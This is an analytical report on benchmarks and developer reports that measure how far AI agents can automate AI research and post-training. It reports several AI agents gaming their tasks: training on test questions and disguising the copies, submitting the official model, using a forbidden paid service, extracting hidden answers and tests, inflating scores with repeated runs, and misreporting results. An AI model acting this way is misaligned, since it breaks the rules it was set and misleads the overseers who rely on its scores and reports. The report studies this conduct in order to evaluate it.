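| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the official model. Opus 4.6 had closed 36% in March, although that figure covers all four base models. About two-thirds of Sol's remaining gap comes from creative writing and competition mathematics.

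The gap is hard to interpret because the developer and the agent have different resources and goals. Official post-training can use thousands of hours of chip time, while the agent gets ten. But the developer has to produce one model that is good at a wide range of tasks, while the agent trains a separate model for each test. This helps to explain why an agent's version of Gemma scored 89% on function calling and Google's own version scored 67%. Even if an agent beat the official average, that would not show that it could produce a general assistant.

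Some agents cheated. A language model audited each run's code for forbidden data and models, and a flagged run received the base model's score. In an extended round of testing, it flagged 23 cases of contamination (training on test material) by five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times to make the model memorise them. Opus 4.6 copied test questions into supposedly synthetic data, and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 abandoned training and submitted the official model.

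GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule. Early on, it noted in its reasoning that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed training runs, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

The paper suggests that more capable agents may be better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the top score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags, so a high score didn't depend on cheating.

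### InnovationEval: finding a new training method

A PostTrainBench agent can do well with methods that everybody knows. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can come up with a better method of its own. As Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe, the yardstick was a published technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper in training, and they had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of chip time and had to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The result is the share of the human improvement that the agent achieved:

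(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's work that fell within the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

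Both models nevertheless reported progress, partly by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary between runs of the same recipe. If their standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points too high, even if the method is useless. Both models acknowledged in their reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also described the new techniques in detail without making clear how little they contributed.

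Implementing SDPO was evidently difficult even when a model did not have to come up with the idea. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and dropped it after several failed experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and could not match its result.

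These early results come from a single, demanding target. SDPO is a published success, and many human researchers could use 3,000 hours of chip time without finding anything comparable. Owen and Bye compared the agents with the finished method, not with people given the same chip time. The 15% therefore shows that the agents couldn't reproduce one good human result, but it doesn't measure how they compare with a typical researcher.

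### Two research questions without a known answer

Both of those benchmarks give the agent a specific number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research where they must also decide what would count as an answer. They argue that submitting AI-written papers to a conference is a poor way to do this because reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the one that gets accepted.

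The team gave an agent the central question of a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public, then asked one or more of the submission's authors to review the agent's paper. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

They did this with two papers, one on the structure of the "personas" that language models can adopt and how to control them, and the other on detecting when a tabular-data model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for model fees, additional compute credit, and access to the open web.

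The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent found the missing directory causing the crashes. The agents needed human help with this part only to fix a bug in OpenClaw and to handle set-up tasks such as credentials. Before the results were in, nine of the eleven co-authors who answered a survey question on this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

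The research was poor, and on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1. They found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own and noted a few minor findings of interest. But the agents tested good hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and discarded the ideas too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

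As instructed, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments, and in about fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented data, and saw them abandon attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. One possible reason for the difference from InnovationEval is that these agents had no single number to improve.

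Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the papers were far from borderline. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness also produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in OpenClaw is an unlikely explanation for them.

### From passing a test to automating the work

If a future model matched the official versions on every PostTrainBench test, that alone would not show that the company behind it had automated post-training. The tasks would also have to resemble the company's own work, and success in that work would have to be as easy to recognise as in the test. The comparison with people would have to give both fair budgets, the agent must not have had access to the answers, and the score would have to reflect the intended work. Even if all this held, the result would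 show only that the model could do the work, and the report would still need evidence on whether the company used it and whether the work went faster.

The tasks are the weakest part of the benchmark evidence. PostTrainBench involves small models, one chip and one narrow goal at a time. Its agents trained the models almost entirely on worked examples. The few agents that also used reinforcement learning, which is central to post-training at the large companies, used it only in simple ways. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work because they need to be scored mechanically. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI, in which AI completes far shorter tasks than benchmark trends would predict.

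How serious this is depends on how AI companies make progress. If progress comes mostly from raising known scores through many small experiments, agents that are good at optimisation could automate a large share of the work. If it depends on asking new questions and recognising dead ends, the shadow evaluations are better evidence of how much agents can automate. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development is of each kind, and no benchmark can measure that from outside the companies.

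A benchmark also comes with an evaluator, which a company would often have to supply for itself. Researchers comparing two training recipes have no answer key to check whether a gain will hold in a larger run. AI reviewers might eventually help with this. They rejected both of the bad papers in the shadow evaluations, but they had no good paper to accept, so the experiment can't show whether they can tell good papers from bad ones. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), an older test with seven research competitions, found that a language model's ratings of how innovative ideas were poorly predicted how well the ideas worked.

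Benchmark scores depend on the harness as well as the model and the budget. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% on PostTrainBench in OpenAI's harness and 7.7% in an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised scores by adding structure around the agent, such as a shared record of data sources or separate steps for planning, training and evaluation. A company with a better harness may therefore get more out of the same model than the benchmark suggests.

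Leaked answers are a growing problem because new models learn from recent publications. InnovationEval works only if the model hasn't seen the target paper in training, and by the time Epoch finished the study, the newest models seemed to have seen it. Unpublished papers avoid this problem only until they come out, and one of the two used in the shadow evaluations has since been published. Practice on similar tasks is a subtler problem. RSI-Dojo produces large numbers of post-training tasks for developers to train agents on. That may teach a real skill, and it doesn't leak any answers, but success on PostTrainBench after thousands of similar exercises would be weaker evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar research.

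### How much a scoring rule can matter

METR's time horizon shows how far the score itself can depend on a decision by the evaluators. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time *t* that people need for it. If *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. A horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can be relied on to work alone for 12 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Those two values imply a *β* of about 0.6, and extending the same curve to 95% success gives about five minutes. An unsupervised training pipeline would need reliability of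 that order at many of its steps.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

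| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

None of the rules is obviously right. Counting an attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

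The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports for METR's original plot, horizons would take more than 18 months to grow that much. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research.

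Smaller choices of method also affect the estimates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the role of human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong. METR uses the average time of people who succeeded at a task. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

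The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, but equal proportional increases in the horizon are not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans two to thirty minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, but beyond thirty minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

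### Why a benchmark can understate automation

In all of these tests the AI works alone, whereas in companies people and AI work together. An agent that fails most of its tests can still save an engineer a lot of time. Suppose a task takes an engineer ten hours, an agent completes it in 40% of attempts, and checking the agent's work takes her one hour. If she lets the agent try first and does the task herself when it fails, she spends an average of 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 hours, 30% less than without the agent. If she also spends half an hour advising the agent and this raises its success rate to 80%, her average falls to 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5 hours.

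The saving depends on how quickly she can check the work. If checking takes five hours, her average with the agent is 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11 hours, and she would be better off without it. Owen and Bye raise this objection about InnovationEval, where misleading reports forced them to check every result.

In the shadow evaluations, the agents had sensible hypotheses and could run the experiments, but they gave up on good ideas after weak tests. This suggests that a person could help most by guiding what they tested next. A supervisor who checked in once a day might have told them to use a larger dataset or try the next idea on the list. Kirgis and colleagues did not test such a team, so it is unknown how much the papers would have improved. With this kind of supervision, though, AI at a company could do most of the hours of work on a project that it could not have completed alone.

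The test conditions can also be harder than those of the actual job. A PostTrainBench agent has to build everything from scratch, while a company already has working training code, data and launch scripts. Its researchers may also have access to a newer model than the public does.

Some of this help and friction shows up only when people do their ordinary work. Chan and colleagues warn that because AI is hard to fit into real working practices, it is unclear how much productivity rises when benchmark results improve. They recommend that companies also run randomised comparisons of people and AI, though these take much more effort than testing a model alone. Similar tasks would be assigned at random to people with AI, people without it and AI alone. This would measure uplift, the improvement in people's speed or quality of work when they have AI, separately from what the AI can do unaided.

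## What developers' technical reports say about AI building models

A technical report is a developer's own account of how it built and tested a model, usually published around the model's release. In 2026, several developers' reports described AI systems taking part in building the model. These reports describe AI working with a developer's own code, data, computers and staff, which benchmarks can't cover. But developers want their models to look good, and they choose what to include.

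Three of the reports make especially large claims. The same questions apply to each: which stages the AI worked on, who set the goal, who chose the data and the evaluator, who approved the large training run, what the developer measured, and what an outsider can check.

### MiniMax: two percentages without a method

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (May 2026) covers a family of language models from the Chinese company MiniMax. The models have 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). MiniMax says the newest model, M2.7, worked on its own development, which the company calls "self-evolution".

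The work took place in the Model Iteration System, a workspace that MiniMax's reinforcement-learning team uses. Researchers plan an experiment and give the agent, M2.7, its goals. M2.7 then follows the training run, reads the logs, looks for the causes of odd measurements, debugs code and adjusts settings. It can continue limited analysis by itself but needs human review for major decisions. MiniMax says an internal version of M2.7 wrote all the code for the harness the agent works in. AI agents also helped prepare training data by turning software changes from the code-hosting site GitHub into practice tasks that a computer can run and score.

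MiniMax states that M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of "the daily iteration workload". The company doesn't say what it counted, over what period, or who made the estimate, and the figure seems to cover only the reinforcement-learning team. The percentage could depend heavily on whether it measures tasks or hours. If an agent takes over five of a researcher's ten daily tasks, and those five take ten minutes each while the other five take an hour each, it has taken over half of the tasks but only 14% of the hours.

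If the figure does refer to hours, then by Amdahl's law, removing 30% to 50% of the work makes the team at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The speed-up is smaller if people spend time checking what the agent did.

The other percentage comes from an experiment in which M2.7 spent 100 rounds improving an in-house programming harness without human help. In each round it analysed failures, changed the code and tested the result. One change was a way to detect agents stuck in a loop. MiniMax reports a "30% performance gain on in-house evaluations" but doesn't name the tests or give the starting score. If the original harness solved 40% of the tasks, the new one could solve 52% (a relative gain) or 70% (a gain in percentage points). MiniMax also doesn't say whether the final score comes from tasks that M2.7 hadn't used during the 100 rounds. If the tasks were the same throughout, part of the gain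 may be luck or a close fit to those tasks. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the experiment improved the harness and left the model's weights unchanged.

So neither figure has a stated method. MiniMax supports its claims better elsewhere in the report. For example, it justifies its choice of attention mechanism by comparing two designs on 21 measures, including several on which the rejected design did better.

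MiniMax does describe the procedure behind one self-evolution result, on MLE-Bench Lite, the set of 22 Kaggle competitions also used to test Frontis-MA1. M2.7 had 24 hours and one chip for each competition. After every attempt it wrote notes and critiqued its work, then used both in the next attempt. Over three trials it won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, compared with 51.5% for M2.5, the previous release, and 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is evidence that M2.7 can do machine-learning engineering, but it doesn't show how much of MiniMax's own engineering the model did.

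MiniMax also claims that the improvement from M2 to M2.7 on agent benchmarks already reflects self-evolution. But when it discusses those scores in detail, it links the largest gains to new kinds of training data. It never compares a model built with the agent's help with one built without it.

M2.7 still comes closer to taking over the developer's role than the models in the other two reports, since, according to MiniMax, it worked on its own further training. How much difference that made is unknown.

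### iCoder-27B: an OpenAI model runs the project

*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account. The team, from the Chinese company DP Technology and several partner institutions, asked how little human involvement an AI agent needs to develop a competitive model. Their agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness. The resulting model, iCoder-27B, appeared in September. It specialises in writing kernels for graphics chips and code that describes digital circuits.

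The agent started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, so it did no pre-training and nobody had to approve a pre-training run.

People first wrote what the paper calls Research Skills, a set of procedures with reusable code. These set the target, the intended order of the training stages, the computing budget, the approved models and data sources, and the tests for correct code. They also included practical knowledge, such as how to launch a job on many machines. Some rules were very specific, such as one requiring the agent to drop any training example that was too long rather than shorten it.

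Within these limits, the agent decided how to transform the data, which experiments to run, what to reward and which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) to keep. It needed human permission to add a dataset or another teacher model, or to change a rule about correctness. People also decided whether to release the model.

The agent first built a pool of 55,462 programming tasks, each with a test that could be run on the answer. For the first round of training, it selected tasks that Qwen failed four times in a row but that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved at least once in four tries. The model that became iCoder then trained on 28,952 of DeepSeek's solutions. As with Frontis-MA1, the model learned partly from a stronger one.

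The second round used self-distillation, the approach behind the SDPO technique in InnovationEval. The model attempts a task, and a copy of it then scores the same attempt with extra information, such as a plan and the error messages from earlier failures. Comparing the copy's scores with the original model's shows which tokens the better-informed copy rates higher.

The agent's first design trained the model directly towards those tokens, and it went badly. On one benchmark the answers became 2.9 times as long, and with more training the model collapsed into repetition. The agent concluded that extra help can make a token look more likely without making the program correct. In its new design, the credit for each token was

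*A* × ((1 − *λ*) + *λw*).

Here *A* is positive if the program did better in its tests than the model's other attempts at the same task, and negative if it did worse. The weight *w* comes from the better-informed copy, and *λ* sets how much that weight counts. Because *w* is always positive, it can change the size of a correction but not its direction, so whether the model becomes more or less likely to write similar code again depends only on the test results.

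The project compared three designs from the same checkpoint, with the same data and training budget. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Before this round | Extra help alone | Test results alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval (circuits from a description) | 73.9 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| RTLLM (working circuits) | 60.5 | 40.5 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| ArchXBench (working circuits) | 22.5 | 11.3 | 23.9 | 36.6 |
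| RealBench (working circuits) | 9.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 26.7 |
| KernelBench, level 2 (correct kernels) | 53 | 43 | 56 | 60 |

This is good evidence that the agent could diagnose a failed training method and replace it with a better one. But the idea of trying self-distillation came from the team, who call it a long-standing "research bet", and the new formula adapts one that other researchers had published. Yang and colleagues write that "the strongest starting bets still came from humans".

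In the last round, which was reinforcement learning, much of the agent's work was repairing evaluators. The model had found ways to earn rewards without doing the task, for example by writing a kernel that only copied its input. The agent added checks that gave such answers no reward. One check rejected valid solutions on KernelBench, so the agent restricted it to the tasks where it was appropriate. The agent also found that the circuit tests had counted some programs as correct even though the simulation had stopped before producing a pass or fail result.

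In Dan Austin's much smaller project, a person had to find the broken evaluator. The team here reports that the agent found and repaired such faults itself, although people had defined what counted as correct.

The finished model scored 68.0% on RTLLM, up from 49.6% for Qwen3.6-27B and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 (66.0%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (64.7%). It produced correct code for 74% of KernelBench's level-2 tasks, compared with Qwen's 28%. It did less well on RealBench, where 26.7% of its circuits worked, compared with 46.7% for InCoder-32B, an older specialised model. The scores are not an entirely independent check, because the team used validation problems from KernelBench and ArchXBench, two of the seven benchmarks in the final results, to monitor the last round of training.

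iCoder never became the developer. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the project throughout, and in the two case studies that follow the main results, iCoder only improves circuits and kernels through repeated attempts. As with AlphaEvolve, better kernels could make later training cheaper, but the team didn't use them for that. The paper's abstract looks forward to each generation of AI becoming "a more capable architect of the next". Its conclusion is more sober: a loop in which AI trains and improves AI "remains beyond immediate reach".

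### Runs too large to repeat

Pre-training is a harder case because a single run can use up most of a project's computing budget. In *No Second Run*, published in November, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether self-improvement stops at pre-training. Their team, from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI, trained a language model called 801-30B-A3B from scratch in three months, on 11.8 trillion tokens. The model has about 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token.

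Developers' technical reports describe self-improvement as a cycle of four steps: propose a change, run it, measure the result, and update the system with what worked. The agents in most public experiments can repeat this cycle many times because each trial takes little time and compute and ends in a clear score. Full pre-training has neither advantage. One run takes months and hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, so most projects can do only one at full length.

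Scores during pre-training can also be misleading. Pre-training is supposed to produce a model that will respond well to post-training, a quality Cai and colleagues call "headroom". A team can raise the scores by mixing worked examples into the training data early, but the model then improves less in post-training.

In the researchers' own run, the model's average score stayed near 61 between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, and a team looking only at that score might have stopped training. But when the researchers gave saved copies from this period the same short post-training, the average score afterwards rose from 65.3 to 66.8 over the period. The averages before and after post-training come from different sets of tests, and the researchers did not repeat the post-training to measure how much its results vary, so the 1.5-point rise is suggestive at best. A later stretch of the run showed a somewhat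 larger rise of 2.4 points.

Cai and colleagues doubt that tests on small models get around this. They argue that small errors in forecasts from small models grow with scale, and that a trial covering architecture, data and infrastructure together would cost as much as the run it was meant to protect. MiniMax, for example, found that a more efficient attention design in one of its earlier models seemed to match the standard design on the usual benchmarks but was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

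*No Second Run* describes replacing the one big cycle with smaller ones that can be repeated. Agents look for faults in the code and data, build parts of the data pipeline against a measurable target, and keep a shared record of what has failed. The researchers use headroom tests to judge the run as a whole.

One fault concerned the model's "experts", specialised sub-networks that each process some of the tokens. Training suffers if a few experts get most of the tokens. In the second of two pilot runs, the average imbalance across layers looked normal, but two layers were badly unbalanced. Agents compared the measurements with more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code and 106 settings, and traced the fault to a change in the penalty for uneven distribution and its interaction with the optimizer, the program that updates the weights. The team then changed several settings. At 3 trillion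 tokens in the main run, the imbalance in one of these layers was about 5 on the team's measure, down from more than 14 in the pilot, but it later rose sharply again.

In another case, a pilot model given the prompt "deepseek" produced what looked like a secret access key, then repeated a configuration file endlessly. Agents searched all 1,053 subsets of the training data for similar text and traced the problem to poorly cleaned code files. People decided which suspicious subsets to investigate first and approved the fixes.

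At 1 trillion tokens, the average score over 22 benchmarks rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The data, settings and infrastructure all changed between runs, so Cai and colleagues don't credit the gain to any single fix, and no one can tell how much of it came from the agents.

#### What the data pipelines produced

Agents did some of their most extensive work on data. In under three months, the team built six pipelines that turned web pages, documents and code into 10.5 trillion unique tokens. Agents improved prompts, helped build classifiers (models that sort text, for example to filter out advertising) and made 36 decisions about which model to use for a step.

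To build a classifier, a person defines what it should detect and a strong model labels a set of test examples. An agent then studies the classifier's errors and revises its instructions. All three classifiers that the paper describes in detail became less accurate in their second version before improving in the third. Their scores measure agreement with the strong model's labels, not with human judgement, so a mistake in the labels could go unnoticed.

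Agents also produced practice data by turning about 260,000 pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) into 220,000 tasks with working environments and tests. Open models attempted each task in nine harnesses, making about two million attempts. Of these, 1.1 million passed the quality checks, totaling more than 100 billion tokens. Some models had cheated by downloading the official fix or rewriting the tests, so agents scanned the attempts for this and flagged suspicious ones for human review or for rebuilding the task.

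That is a lot of data for a new team to make, but it was a small part of the model's training. Only the last stage included a separate share of agent attempts, set at 15% of 200 billion tokens, which is about 30 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the whole run. AI contributed more to the data overall, because models also rewrote mathematical texts and corrected scanned documents.

#### Does an unrepeatable run prevent a closed loop?

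The argument about cost depends on the budget, and it is sound for a team that can afford only one large run. Even this team had some chance to try again, since its two pilots used 4 trillion tokens in total, about a third as many as the main run. A richer company could repeat a run of this size many times, but it would face the same difficulty with its largest model.

A closed learning loop also doesn't require anyone to repeat a run, since each generation would need only one. But its mistakes would be expensive and it would be slow, completing at most four rounds a year at three months per run.

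*No Second Run* does not claim to have built a loop of that kind. It defines recursive self-improvement as improvement of the whole project, including the researchers, agents and infrastructure, and the model in training need not improve anything itself. This is a legitimate subject, but the definition stretches the term a long way, since a company with no AI agents could qualify if its engineers kept good records and learned from their mistakes.

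### The three accounts compared

| Question | MiniMax-M2.7 | iCoder-27B | 801-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which stages did AI work on? | Reinforcement learning, practice tasks, harness code | Data preparation and all post-training | Data preparation, fault-finding during pre-training |
| Who set the goal? | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Who chose the data and evaluator? | Not stated for the two headline figures | People approved sources and correctness tests; the agent built the task pool and rewards | People defined what to look for; AI labelled test sets and built much of the pipeline |
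| Who approved the large run? | People made the major decisions | No pre-training; people set the budget and the agent launched runs within it | Apparently the team, which also approved fixes to the data |
| What did the developer measure? | Share of workload, harness gain, benchmark scores | Benchmark scores, comparisons of training methods | Benchmark scores, headroom, output of the data pipelines |
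| What can an outsider check? | The model's abilities, but neither headline figure | The model's scores; the paper links to the model and code | The model's scores, once the promised release is out |

In every case, an outsider can learn more about the finished model than about how much of the work was done by the agent and how much by engineers. A high score shows that the project succeeded, but it would be the same whether the agent did nearly everything or engineers repeatedly stepped in to fix its work.

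### What the reports leave out

None of the three reports gives the number of hours people worked. This omission is especially odd in the iCoder paper, because its central question is how little human involvement is enough. Yang and colleagues describe human input as dense but infrequent. Experts write down what they know at the start, which may take a long time, and then rarely intervene.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a team would need 2,000 hours to develop a model by hand. With an agent, it spends 1,200 hours writing procedures and 300 hours supervising, which saves 25% of the time. If the next project can reuse the procedures unchanged, it needs only the 300 hours of supervision, which saves 85%. The first iCoder could be a modest success or the start of much larger savings, and the paper has no figures that show which.

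The reports also don't give the number of human interventions. The accounts of iCoder and 801-30B-A3B identify the points at which a person had to make a decision, which is more than most companies disclose, but their descriptions would fit an agent that needed permission five times or five hundred times. The reasons for the interventions matter too, because approving a new dataset may be a formality, while rescuing a stalled project could mean that the agent had reached the limit of its ability.

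The reports differ in how fully they cover failed attempts. MiniMax describes none from M2.7's 100 rounds. Yang and colleagues describe many in useful detail, but almost all of them led to a repair that worked. Cai and colleagues admit that one of their repairs did not fully last. None of the three gives a total like the one Ning and colleagues gave for their specialist agents. Without one, readers can't tell whether a story about an agent overcoming obstacles comes from a reliable agent or from one that produced a few successes among hundreds of useless experiments.

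Developers also have little reason to publish a report when their agent fails to build a good model. The published reports may therefore give too favourable a picture of how often agents succeed at this, even if every one is accurate.

The most serious omission is a comparison with the same work done without AI. iCoder is much better than the model it started from, but human engineers with the same data and computing power might have done as well or better. Cai and colleagues come closest when they say that agents and shared records helped them resolve five faults in about a month, whereas such problems "can take months" otherwise. But the "months" estimate is recalled from other projects, where the faults may have been harder.

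Running GPT-5.6 Sol on the iCoder project again without the human-written Research Skills would also show how much those procedures had helped and how much the agent had contributed on its own.

### The developers' side

Developers can fairly reply that nobody else has published anything comparable. Public experiments on closed loops mostly use models small enough to train in hours. The developers' reports describe training on trillions of tokens, faults that no single team could have traced alone, and tests that broke in ways a benchmark's designers would have fixed beforehand. They are among the few sources on where AI helps in a large project and where people still step in.

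Some of the reports also include caveats. Yang and colleagues disclaim full autonomy in both their introduction and their conclusion, and warn that their case studies are not controlled tests of efficiency. Cai and colleagues point out where several changes happened at once and where a result comes from a single run. MiniMax calls its self-evolution an "early" form. These caveats deserve as much weight as the headline claims, and they are good reasons not to read the reports as announcing a closed loop.

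Some omissions have practical causes too. A company may not want competitors to know how many experiments a result took. A full comparison may also be too expensive. As *No Second Run* explains, a team that can afford only one run of 11.8 trillion tokens can't pay for a second run without agents just to measure the difference.

That excuse doesn't apply to the smaller jobs inside the run. A team could randomly assign faults or classifiers to engineers with and without an agent, and record how long each job took. Five faults would be too few to show much, but a project with six data pipelines has many more small jobs than that. Counting interventions should be even easier. The rules for iCoder's agent required it to keep an experiment log and record its decisions, so the team may already have most of the data it would need.

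## Company figures on AI-written code, agent labour and speed-ups

Besides technical reports on individual models or model families, AI companies publish statistics about their staff as a whole, compiled from code repositories and usage logs. Most headlines about AI building AI come from these statistics. Several have a better-documented method than MiniMax's percentages, but even an accurate count may not show how much faster a company's research is going.

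### The share of code that AI writes

Google says AI writes 75% of its code, and Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of its own. Anthropic's figure is the fraction of lines merged into its production code that its records attribute to Claude. That fraction was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Since what a company counts can change its figure by ten points, the gap between Google and Anthropic means little unless both count the same way.

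Anthropic considers its 80% figure for Claude-written code conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer since 2024 supports this. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the lines merged in the second quarter of 2026, the other 20% would be 1.6 times (0.2 × 8) what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are unlikely to be typing 60% more code than before, so machines probably wrote much of the remainder too.

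AI can write most of the lines without saving much work. Suppose an engineer writes 100 difficult lines herself, and Claude adds 400 lines of routine tests that she would otherwise have skipped. Claude would have written 80% of the code without saving her any time. A count of lines also leaves out who decided what to build and who checked that it worked.

Outsiders can't verify the companies' figures for AI-written code, but they can look for traces of AI in published code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a search of between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from 224 organisations. By the end of the period, 17% of the pull requests showed traceable use of AI. The same methods found none in early 2024, which suggests few false positives. The true share could be much higher, since AI can write code without leaving a trace.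 A company's public code may also differ from the private code it uses to train models.

### Agent labour

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures the work of AI agents by their total running time, counting every eight hours as one "agent-workday". As of mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, including the time of sub-agents that other agents start. That is about the same as one agent running day and night for every full-time member of staff, including managers and people who build research infrastructure.

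*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that OpenAI's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each day its researchers work. OpenAI measured the agents' running time, not their output. If ten agents each spend an hour on the same bug, they add ten hours to the total, whether or not any of them fixes it.

Running time can also understate what agents contribute. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days of work. On OpenAI's measure, the two hours would count as a quarter of an agent-workday.

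Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI's researchers were each running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. The earlier figure of 3.1 was per human workday, which is about 2.2 per calendar day if people work five days out of seven. Agent labour would then have grown about 2.6-fold in two months, whereas comparing the published numbers directly gives 1.8-fold.

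OpenAI also values its agent use at the prices it charges outside customers. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *Research acceleration*, the company's November update, gives the October amounts as $2,400 and $23,000. These amounts are not what OpenAI spends to run the agents, and switching to a more expensive model would raise them even if the agents did no more work.

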